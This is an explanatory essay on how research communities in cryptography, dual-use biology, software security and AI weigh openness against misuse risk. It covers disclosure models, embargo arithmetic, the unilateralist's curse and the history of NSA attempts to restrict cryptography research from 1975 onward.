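# How cheaper exploitation changes what research communities share: cryptography, dual-use biology, software vulnerabilities and AI safety

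## Openness norms and the ways research is restricted

An openness norm is a research community's shared expectation that its members publish their findings, methods and data for anyone to use. Most academic fields have one, but it is harder to uphold when a finding could do damage, such as a way to break a cipher, a mutation that helps a virus spread, or a flaw in a program that runs on a billion phones. Such work is called dual-use research because its results can be used for both good and harm. Exploitation means using a research finding to cause harm its authors did not intend.

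Cryptographers, biologists and software vulnerability researchers have argued about publication for decades, and they have not all moved in the same direction. Their history is messier than the common view that communities share freely while their findings are hard to exploit and start to withhold them once exploitation becomes easy. AI safety researchers now have the same argument about their own tests, tools and findings, and they often borrow their reasoning from the older fields.

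### Merton's norm and the reasons for sharing

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic statement of the openness norm in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He called it "communism", meaning common ownership, and described it as one of four rules that scientists consider binding. Under this rule, findings belong to the community, and discoverers have no say over how others use them. They keep only recognition, such as a name on a law or theorem. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of the norm. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. People admired Cavendish's talent but thought his silence selfish, although he gained nothing by it. The rule was unwritten, so Merton inferred it partly from such disapproval. He also held that scientists follow it because they think it right, not merely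 because it is efficient.

The 1982 Corson report on scientific communication and national security, quoted at length in the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, lists several more practical reasons for openness. Sharing results lets others catch errors, build on the work and avoid repeating it. Scientists also compete to publish first.

Credit goes only to whoever publishes first. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017) that this rewards publication after a discovery and secrecy before it. Everyone would do better if everyone shared their unfinished work, but each scientist does better by holding back, so sharing needs a norm to enforce it. Heesen disagreed in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), because large discoveries usually come in publishable steps. A scientist who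 publishes a step gets credit at once, while withholding it gives a head start on the next step but risks losing the credit to a rival. In Heesen's model, sharing is often in a scientist's interest even when nobody expects it. Sharing could therefore collapse fairly fast if Strevens is right that it depends on expectations, whereas on Heesen's account it can survive a good deal of disapproval or indifference unless the incentives change substantially.

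Scientists can support openness and still withhold results for reasons unrelated to misuse. In a survey of geneticists reported in American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002), 91% agreed that scientists should share results freely with all their peers, but 51% also agreed that they should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. About 30% had withheld results from other academics before publication in the previous three years, most of them to protect their own or their students' chance to publish. Another reason for not sharing, given by 28%, was that others would not return the favour.

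In *For Money or Glory?*, Hong and Walsh (2008) compared surveys of mathematicians, physicists and experimental biologists taken about 30 years apart and found that secrecy had risen, most of all in biology. By 1998 only 13% of experimental biologists felt safe discussing current work with everyone doing similar research. Secrecy correlated most strongly with fear that a competitor would get there first. A field can therefore become much more secretive without its findings becoming more dangerous.

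### Norm, habit, law and company policy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) takes its definition from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. People follow a social norm, on this definition, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to follow it too. Sanctions may back up the second belief. The entry contrasts norms with habits such as brushing one's teeth, which people would keep doing even if they learned that their neighbours had stopped.

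So a drop in sharing is weak evidence that a norm has changed. Over two-thirds of the geneticists said that the effort of sharing unpublished results influenced what they did. If that effort grew, they might share less even though the norm was unchanged. *Normative dissonance in science*, a survey of 3,247 US scientists with federal health funding, found that they largely endorsed the ideals of research but thought their colleagues typically fell well short of them.

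The law can stop researchers from sharing their work regardless of what their colleagues think. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of a patent application. Most other research in the United States is open by default, and a 1985 presidential directive leaves federally funded basic research unrestricted unless the government formally classifies it. Legal restrictions can also match scientists' own norms. According to the National Academies, scientists broadly accept secrecy about nuclear weapons design, although the statute alone doesn't show that they do.

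A company's policy binds only its employees. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes Google's statement that it reviews research for potential abuse before releasing it. Managers can quickly adopt or drop such a policy. Nobody can repeal a norm by decision, although norms sometimes collapse suddenly, as the acceptance of smoking in public did.

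*Merton Redux*, in Issues in Science and Technology, interprets Merton's norms as an attempt to protect science from state control. On that reading, a government that orders scientists to keep quiet is overriding the norm of openness, and their obedience is weak evidence of whether they still hold it.

### From full publication to silence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, place the options on a spectrum from full publication to non-disclosure. The order is rough because a researcher can separately restrict what is released, when it is released, and who receives it.

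In 2003 a researcher published in full a method for working out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Full publication is rarer than scientists' talk of openness suggests. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few AI groups always release a system that others can run, and that many leave out the data or code needed to repeat the work, often for practical or commercial reasons. Anyone measuring a retreat from openness has to compare it with what the field actually did before, which may already have been fairly closed.

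Researchers can delay a release without cutting any of its content. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but held back the larger versions because of possible misuse and then released them in stages.

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers who find a flaw report it privately to those who can fix it, then tell the public after it is fixed or a deadline passes. The private period is called an embargo. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, name Google's Project Zero, a security research team, among the groups that work to strict deadlines.

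Redaction means publishing a result with key data or methods removed. The journal *Nature* considered this and rejected it as a general policy in 2012. Its editor Philip Campbell, whose account appears in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), argued that the cuts would disable peer review and later research. He thought sending the missing parts to selected readers was equally impractical, because it was unclear who would hold the data, who would choose the readers, and how a university would keep the material confidential.

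Those are persistent problems with managed access, which gives data, tools or details only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A University of Washington team used a light form of it for Grover, a model they built to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it. For several months, researchers had to email the team to get the largest version.

Researchers can also prove that they have a result without publishing its details. A group at Google Quantum AI reduced the resources a future quantum computer would need to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that secures Bitcoin and much else. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of the attack needs 1,200 logical qubits, each an error-corrected unit made of hundreds of physical qubits, and 90 million Toffoli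 gates, the resource-intensive elementary operations that set the running time. In earlier work on RSA, another widely used cryptosystem, the group had published its circuits in full. This time it instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing why.

In rough outline, the team first committed itself to one secret circuit by publishing the circuit's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. A program then used the circuit's bytes to generate nine thousand random test inputs, so that the team could not pick convenient ones, and checked that the circuit correctly added points on the curve, the step of the attack that needs the most computing resources. The proof shows that the program ran and the circuit passed, and outsiders can verify this without seeing the circuit. The team concedes that the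 framing gives away two facts about its general approach, neither surprising to specialists.

Galileo and Robert Hooke used an early, cruder version of this idea when they announced discoveries as anagrams, which established the date of a claim without helping rivals. But an anagram could not show that the claim was true, and their aim was to protect their credit.

Silence, which Cavendish chose, is the most extreme restriction. It is also the hardest to study, because an unannounced result usually leaves no public trace. Most cases that historians can examine are ones where silence failed or somebody later broke it.

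### Two costs and three fields

Exploitation can become easier in two ways. Turning a known finding into harm can take less skill, time and money, which makes publication more dangerous because more readers can act on what they read. Reaching the same finding independently can also take less, which makes secrecy less useful because attackers can find it themselves. Software that turns a bug report into a working attack has the first effect, software that finds the bug without any report has the second, and one tool may well have both.

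Research in cryptography usually produces a new cipher or a way to break one. Governments have worried about both, because a break helps spies and thieves, and a strong cipher helps criminals hide from the police. The research needs little more than pencil, paper and ordinary computers. Designers can replace a broken algorithm, but it can take years for everyone who relies on it to switch. Cryptographers have long held that only the key should be secret in a well-designed system, so they see publication as a way to find weaknesses.

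Dual-use biology covers findings such as a change that makes a pathogen spread more easily, or a method for making one. State weapons programmes could exploit these findings, and perhaps so could a small group with a competent laboratory. The same basic science serves medicine and weapons, so it is hard to restrict only the dangerous part. No single party can fix the weakness that a finding exposes, and some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. There is therefore no date on which it becomes safe to lift an embargo.

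A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend. Criminals and intelligence services exploit such flaws. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure, distinguishes the finder of a flaw from the vendor, who makes the product, and the deployer, who has to install the patch. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks. But people other than the vendor can find flaws too, and a flaw that one person keeps private can always be rediscovered, meaning that someone else finds it independently.

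### The claim in four parts

The claim that cheaper exploitation erodes openness bundles together four statements, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. Exploitation got cheaper.
2. Restriction followed.
3. The cheaper exploitation caused the restriction.
4. The community changed its own norm, rather than having a state or an employer impose the change.

The best evidence for the first is a series of cost estimates over time, as long as it keeps the two costs separate. Dated policies and publication records can settle the second, because they show what a field released before and after.

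The third claim is harder to establish. Documents record the reasons people gave, and people who withhold a result have a motive to cite safety when the real reason is a competitor or a patent. If a neighbouring field closed up just as much while its findings stayed harmless, danger is probably not the explanation. Mathematical models can show whether self-interested researchers would respond to cheaper exploitation as claimed, but not whether any of them did. Cases where a withheld result later came out show whether secrecy gained time, which is much better evidence of whether restriction was wise than of why anyone chose it.

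Surveys can help show whether a norm of openness has changed, but most measure only half of the norm. Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, analysed answers from 39,699 researchers, who were asked, among other things, whether researchers should openly share new findings with colleagues. That question records what researchers think is right, but not what they believe others expect of them, which on Bicchieri's definition is what holds a norm in place. Whether researchers criticise others for withholding work or for publishing it may be a better sign. Many prominent researchers criticised OpenAI for holding back GPT-2, whereas under a reversed norm they would have criticised a company for publishing.

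The Google result meets the first three parts about as well as a single case can, if the team's stated reason for withholding its circuits is sincere, but it does not establish the fourth, a shared expectation. The estimated number of physical qubits needed for the attack fell nearly twentyfold, although nobody has yet built a machine that large. Babbush and colleagues then withheld their circuits, citing the risk of misuse. However, the team works for one company, consulted the US government before publishing, and is still urging other groups to follow. It also reports that Scott Aaronson, a prominent researcher in the field, has swung between advocating total non-disclosure and full transparency.

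## Models of when publication helps attackers and when sharing breaks down

Publishing a dangerous finding helps both people who want to misuse it and people who want to guard against it. Shevlane and Dafoe built a framework for judging which group gains more. They call this the offence-defence balance of knowledge, adapting a term that international relations scholars use for weapons such as the machine gun. The framework deals only with security, and mainly with deliberate misuse, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

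### Who gains from a publication

Publication gives attackers little if they can discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason to publish, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This rule is sensible for a field that can coordinate, because without it every laboratory can use the same excuse. But it doesn't predict what other laboratories will do, so a laboratory that follows it alone may hold back a result for six months and then see a rival publish it.

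Attackers also have to be able to apply what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others help only attackers who also have money, equipment and further expertise. Defensive research can help attackers too, since the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

Publication therefore helps attackers of middling ability most, because the most capable would have found the result on their own and the least capable can't use it even with the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call the band in between the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes nearly everyone able to use it. If a publication includes working attack code, the zone extends to people with very little skill. One AI paper can have several zones at once. The idea helps strong groups that had not quite reached it, the code helps weaker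 groups, and the trained model helps anyone who could not afford to train one. Even if a hostile state could have done the research itself, publication may still help the many other wrongdoers who could not.

Publication helps defenders only if they learn something new from it. If there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders already know about it. They also need a remedy and a way to spread it. Software often has both, since patches are often quick to write and many computers install them automatically. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme. If someone had published uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but centrifuge blueprints would not have helped either country build better bunkers.

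AI researchers borrowed much of their early argument about publication from software security, and OpenAI described its staged GPT-2 release as "responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe warned against this borrowing because AI misuse often exploits social habits rather than code. In one case, criminals telephoned a company using an artificial copy of its chief executive's voice. Recognising people by voice is a useful habit, and nobody can patch it. Automated detection may not solve the problem either. When the developers of Grover, a fake-news generator, removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

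The framework is a checklist without weights, so two careful people could apply it to the same paper and disagree. Its treatment of AI, written in 2020, is also dated in one respect, because AI models now find flaws in ordinary software, where patches do exist. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), by Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. The lessons from software therefore fit some AI findings well and others barely.

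### When hiding works

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity holds where disclosure mainly helps defenders, and the soldiers' slogan that loose lips sink ships holds where it mainly helps attackers. Where disclosure helps both a great deal, the problem is to share information among defenders without giving it to everyone else. Where it helps neither, as with facts already in the public domain, disclosure hardly matters.

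An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains why the programmers are so often right about computers. In Swire's example, a pit covered with leaves may well catch the first trespasser, but it won't catch the second if the first climbs out and tells him. Hiding works when attackers get only one try, learn nothing from trying, or cannot tell each other what they learned. Attackers on mass-market software usually face none of these limits. If a designer puts traps on eleven of the twelve ways to break into a program, an attacker with a single copy will probably hit a trap, but one with a dozen copies can lose eleven and then post the twelfth route online. Passwords are an exception, because each user has a different one and learning Bob's doesn't reveal Alice's.

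Swire noticed, however, that attack methods spread more slowly than the internet would allow. Experts told him that many attackers were "script kiddies" who followed someone else's instructions and got stuck if, say, step 23 failed. It therefore made sense to wait for a patch before announcing a flaw, and to describe the flaw in terms that only professionals could act on. This advice depends on published attacks being hard to use. A tool that can fix the failed step for a novice removes much of the protection, and Landolt and colleagues cite several demonstrations of AI models exploiting publicly known flaws on their own.

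In his 2004 article, Swire concluded that computer and physical security do not differ in any necessary way. When he presented the article on a mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" asked Aitel (2004), pointing out that people notice when somebody steals a chair. This is a serious problem for secrecy because defenders who keep a flaw private usually cannot tell when an attacker has found it too, so they may go on trusting an embargo that has already failed.

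Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, put more weight on what happens after a flaw becomes known. He had come to biosecurity from software engineering. Computer security researchers break systems to improve them and publish detailed accounts that teach others to do the same, but many of his new colleagues in biosecurity discouraged even looking for weaknesses. Kaufman thought both cultures were reasonable. A software company can issue a fix, programmers can avoid repeating the mistake, and users have fairly easy ways to protect themselves. Biology has no vendor to issue a fix, a specific fix can take years to develop, and a general one may be impossible.

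This account explains the culture a field needs better than the culture it has. Kaufman mentions a second group of biologists, whose norms formed when the main threats were natural, and who are even more open than computer security researchers although they have no vendor either. Locks also fit the account poorly. Locksmiths called the researcher who published the master-key attack in 2003 irresponsible, but he came from computer security, as Shevlane and Dafoe note. Both sides faced the same flaw and the same expensive remedy, so training and habit evidently matter as well. Money also matters. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up, separates a company's security reasons for secrecy from its wish to beat competitors.

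### An illustration: exposure before a fix

A simple calculation shows how the speed of a fix and the speed of rediscovery interact. The assumptions are illustrative. Someone reports a flaw privately, and the vendor takes F days to fix it. Meanwhile attackers find the flaw independently at a constant rate of r per day, and they can exploit it at once. If they find it on day 20 of a 90-day embargo, users are exposed for 70 days. If they don't find it in time, users are not exposed at all. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

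expected exposure before the fix = F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r

The term after the minus sign is the average number of days within the embargo during which the secret holds.

With an embargo of 90 days and a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, RAND's estimate for one private stockpile of flaws, expected exposure is about 0.65 days, or 16 hours. If AI makes discovery so much easier that attackers find half of such flaws within 90 days, expected exposure rises to about 25 days. If the vendor can cut the time to a fix to 30 days at that faster rate of discovery, exposure falls to about 3.2 days. Fixing the flaw three times as fast removes nearly seven-eighths of the exposure because attackers have less time to find the flaw and less time to use it.

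Under the same assumptions, immediate publication would expose users for the full 90 days. Even when attackers find half the flaws during the embargo, secrecy still reduces exposure by 65 days on average. Faster rediscovery alone therefore does not justify dropping the embargo. Publication would also have to shorten the time to a fix to less than 25 days in this example, or less than 16 hours at the slower rate of rediscovery. It may speed up fixes to some extent. In a model by Arora and colleagues, summarised by Landolt and colleagues, the threat of disclosure makes vendors work faster, so the best policy is a deadline somewhere between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy.

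Where no fix exists, secrecy only delays attackers, by an average of 1/r days, which is about 17 years at the slower rate and about 130 days at the faster one.

The formula leaves out everything that happens after the fix, including late patching. A patch reveals the flaw because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. Landolt and colleagues say this now takes hours, down from days or weeks. If users install a patch at a steady pace over 60 days and attackers can use it to find the flaw on the first day, the average user is exposed for another 30 days, which is more than the 25 days of exposure from fast rediscovery before the fix.

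Landolt and colleagues include late patching in a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it. The defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Each side's chance of completing a step depends on the AI model it has. Giving both sides a better model does not help the defender and can leave it worse off, because the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Giving the defender the model early does help, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because the success rates come from a panel of language models, not observed attacks.

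The time to a fix may not stay constant either. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that backlogs grow and exposure lengthens once usable reports arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. The best long series shows little sign of this so far. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026, but that figure covers only flaws that vendors fixed. In Patch the Planet, another effort the review covers, owners had fixed 506 of 2,118 reported flaws by November 2026.

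*SoK* also found no noticeable drop in the time from disclosure to attack in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited flaws. This seems at odds with the claim that attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Attackers may have this ability but mostly not be using it, or they may be using it undetected. A catalogue of known attacks can't show which is true, for the reason Aitel gave.

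The rate of rediscovery also varies with the type of flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that AI finds memory-safety flaws most easily because they crash the program or set off an automatic checker, which lets a model test its guesses with almost no effort. Secrecy may already have little value for those flaws but still have considerable value for subtler ones. Some people who rediscover a flaw will also report it instead of using it, but the formula treats them all as attackers.

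### How sharing unravels and how secrecy fails

Researchers may publish when it is unwise, or withhold work when publishing is wise, because what each of them does depends partly on what the others do. In *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists*, Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2009) modelled two scientists competing for a prize who could each use the other's data.

Some invented numbers illustrate their game. The prize is worth 10 and the other scientist's data are worth 1. If both share or both refuse, each has an even chance of the prize. If only one shares, that scientist's chance is 30% and the other's is 70%. Each can expect 6 if both share and 5 if neither does. If only one shares, that scientist can expect 3 and the other 8. Each does better by refusing whatever the other does, so two scientists who deal with each other only once will not share.

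They may share if they expect to meet again. Suppose each shares until the other refuses, and then refuses for good. Refusing gains 2 now and loses 1 in every later round, so sharing lasts as long as both expect at least two more rounds. If the prize doubles, they must expect at least four. The researchers' survey of bioscientists in Britain and Germany found less sharing where competition was stronger and patents mattered more, which fits the general pattern. So do the interviews with stem cell scientists in *A good collaboration is based on unique contributions from each side*, one of whom had stopped working with people who would not treat sharing as "a two-way interactive thing".

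The game has no attackers, but the danger of misuse can be added as a penalty for sharing. Suppose the sharer loses half a point each time, through blame or worry. Refusing to share then gains 2.5 points, and the later loss shrinks to 0.5 points a round, so the scientists must expect five more rounds to keep sharing. If the penalty rises to a full point, no number of rounds is enough. Sharing could therefore survive a growing danger for a while and then stop suddenly. However, most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the scientists' bargain. Cheaper exploitation changes the scientists' behaviour only if critics, employers, the law or their own consciences make them bear some of that harm.

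Withholding can spread through a field in a similar way. Mukherjee and Stern (2009), in *Disclosure or secrecy?*, modelled successive generations of researchers and found that openness and secrecy can both be stable under the same conditions. A researcher who keeps work secret gets the same reward whatever later generations do, while part of the reward for disclosure comes from later researchers using the work. Society does better under openness wherever both outcomes are stable. A field that turned to secrecy during a scare might therefore stay secretive after the danger had passed.

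One scientist's silence is less likely to trigger this if, as Heesen argues, credit for intermediate results makes sharing worthwhile. Fields that reward only the finished discovery would then be most at risk.

A single publication can end a secret, whereas an open field can tolerate a few members who withhold their work. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine a team that has accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most members think publication too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Everyone on the team means well, but the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable view of publishing, and that person is the most likely to be wrong.

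The problem grows with the number of people who hold the secret. Suppose publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each holder's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each holder then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publication worthwhile. If N holders judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, which is about 50% for four holders and 97% for twenty.

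Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, or defer to the group. In the example, a majority vote among five holders cuts the chance of a wrong release from 58% to about 3%. The same logic counts against giving everyone a veto. If four reviewers must all approve a paper whose true value is +1, they will wrongly block it about half the time.

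The calculation exaggerates the danger where people's errors coincide. If four colleagues have all heard the same arguments, the chance that at least one of them publishes may be hardly higher than it would be for one person alone. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that mavericks who defied their contemporaries seem to have done much good, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this as a reason to reject a general rule of deference. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that its dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part. A commenter on the essay noted that the model assumes everyone acts for the common good. It therefore applies better to a secret that colleagues keep to protect the public than to one that officials keep to protect themselves.

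### What follows when the costs fall

The embargo example can also show what happens when attacks take less time to build. Suppose attackers who know of a flaw once needed 60 days to build an attack and now need no time. Attackers again find 5.7% of flaws a year when discovery is slow, and they find half within 90 days when it is fast. The vendor always takes 90 days to fix the flaw.

| Use and discovery | Exposure after immediate publication (days) | Exposure under an embargo (days) | Days the embargo saves |
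|---|---|---|---|
| Slow use, slow discovery | 30 | 0.07 | 30 |
| Fast use, slow discovery | 90 | 0.65 | 89 |
| Slow use, fast discovery | 30 | 3.2 | 27 |
| Fast use, fast discovery | 90 | 25 | 65 |

If exploitation becomes cheaper and nothing else changes, an embargo becomes much more valuable, and most of the other models also support restriction. The Goldilocks zone extends to less skilled attackers. In Swire's scheme, disclosure helps attackers more, and the bargain that supports sharing weakens if researchers bear some of the blame. Secrets may even become easier to keep. If the value of publishing falls from −1 to −2, each holder's chance of misjudging it drops to about 2%, and the chance that at least one of four holders publishes drops from 50% to 9%.

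Cheaper discovery on its own reduces what the embargo saves, though only from 30 days to 27 in this example. It also lowers the upper end of the Goldilocks zone, because more attackers find the result for themselves. More well-meaning people find it too, and if the value of release stays at −1, going from four holders to twenty makes a wrong release almost certain. The effect of cheaper discovery on sharing among colleagues is harder to predict. A scientist who can easily produce the same data as colleagues gains less from theirs, and so has less reason to share in return. But a scientist who withholds a result is also more likely to lose the credit for it, which is a reason to publish quickly.

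If finding and exploiting flaws both become easier, the outcome depends on how much easier each becomes. In the table, the embargo saves 65 days instead of 30, so the case for it grows stronger even though attackers find flaws much faster. But an embargo cannot save more than 1/r days on average, which is the time attackers take to find the flaw themselves. If they need only a week, it saves at most seven days out of 90, however easy the flaw is to exploit. AI could therefore strengthen the case for embargoes at first and undermine it later, when vendors would gain far more from fixing flaws faster than from keeping them secret more effectively.

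Fields that have no fix for the dangers they discover lack this option. As discovery gets easier, keeping a finding secret delays attackers for less time, and as findings get easier to use, each leak does more damage. These fields would have reason to restrict publication more while expecting less protection from it, and to rely more on controlling other things an attacker needs, such as materials and equipment.

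Kaufman's argument leads to a different prediction from the others. If a field's culture depends on what happens after a flaw becomes known, easier exploitation should not change that culture unless it also changes how quickly or fully people can repair the damage. Biology is a good test because it still has no vendor to issue a fix. If biologists became more guarded anyway, something other than the prospect of a fix must be the reason.

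## Cryptography: government controls and researchers' resistance, 1975 to 2026

Until the 1970s the US government had a near-monopoly on cipher research. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, did the work in secret. In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Before that, they would have needed a courier or some other safe channel. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, found that the NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had seen no secret material.

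In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, a cipher that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had devised at MIT. The three offered to mail a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

### A letter, two secrecy orders and some grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium that would include more of them. Meyer warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the law, because US arms-export regulations covered cryptography. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress anyone's research. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, as Wallerstein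 noted in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), an appendix to the Corson report.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal, but he couldn't rule out prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He added informally that Stanford would defend Hellman but couldn't go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, wanted to present their own papers anyway. After talking to their families, they agreed to stand on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action, and the papers came out. According to Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, the Justice Department later concluded in an internal memorandum that using the export rules to stop cryptographers from publishing was unconstitutional.

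Hellman had tried to cooperate before any of this by asking NSA staff which areas of research he should avoid, but they wouldn't tell him. It is hard to see how researchers could have restrained themselves without knowing which secrets their work would compromise.

The government had a stronger legal position when an inventor applied for a patent. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act. He risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date, and did not say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both cases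 caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order that October, before any court had ruled on either.

Research grants gave the NSA a less visible way to influence cryptography. In 1975, according to Pierce, it tried to stop the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of American academic science, from supporting cryptography research. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for the idea that only the NSA could fund such work. From 1977 the NSF let the NSA comment on proposals but reserved the right to ignore objections made without reasons.

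The NSA had already approved the most important proposal, for the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the wording was too general for anyone to spot the threat. Reviewers have to guess from a proposal what the research will find.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would end up classified. The NSF funded him in December 1980 on the condition that he report any results that might need classifying and withhold them for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its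 cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. MIT negotiated different wording, which delayed Rivest's grant until September 1981.

### Voluntary review

An internal NSA panel had given Inman three options: do nothing, ask for a new law, or try voluntary measures. He tried for a law first. The NSA's internal history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade and research. Hellman also pointed out that if the government stopped researchers from publishing a paper, they would give a hundred talks about it first.

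Only voluntary measures remained. In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered and rejected compulsory prepublication review, in which the NSA would examine every cryptography manuscript for security risk. One reason was that none of them had sought a security clearance for the task, so they couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed.

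They recommended a trial of voluntary review instead. Authors would send the NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors would not have to comply, even after the committee's review.

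Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for more control.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way, a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It thought that two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. But the count covers only authors who chose to take part, so it doesn't show what the others were writing.

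The NSA was not satisfied either. It disliked the precedent and disliked reviewing papers at the same time as journals, because other people already had the manuscripts by then. It mainly feared that a "blockbuster", a single paper with a radical breakthrough, would slip through, and it expected the risk to grow as more people joined the field. By 1984 Pierce considered the scheme a failure and wanted Congress to pass a law for limited compulsory review, but Congress didn't. The voluntary scheme lasted about a decade, and Inman recalled that it fell apart because people had found so many new uses for cryptography.

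Wallerstein had noticed early on that the arrangement depended on unusual conditions. There were only a few dozen cryptographers, and most of them worked together. The NSA was technically competent to judge their papers, and few papers caused trouble. He thought the arrangement would be much harder to copy in other fields. Cryptography soon grew beyond a few dozen researchers.

### What became cheap, and who lost by it

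In cryptography, protecting information became easier. A strong cipher had once required a government's mathematicians and some way to distribute keys by hand, but after 1977 it required only a published paper and a computer, and computers were getting cheaper every year. Discovery had also become easier, since university researchers were now finding what the NSA considered its own.

"Exploitation" is a slightly odd word for the result, because cryptographers intended to make messages unreadable to eavesdroppers. They didn't intend to help any particular foreign army, but an army could use the ciphers as easily as a bank could.

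American codebreakers had read a Japanese code before the Battle of Midway, and in 1972 the NSA deciphered Soviet negotiating positions during talks on limiting nuclear arms, which helped American diplomats win a ban on anti-missile systems. Published research put this kind of work at risk, because foreign governments could use it to adopt ciphers that the NSA couldn't break, or to find and replace their own weak codes. They could also use it to find weaknesses in American codes, and replacing American equipment would have been slow. In 1982 some machines still in service dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

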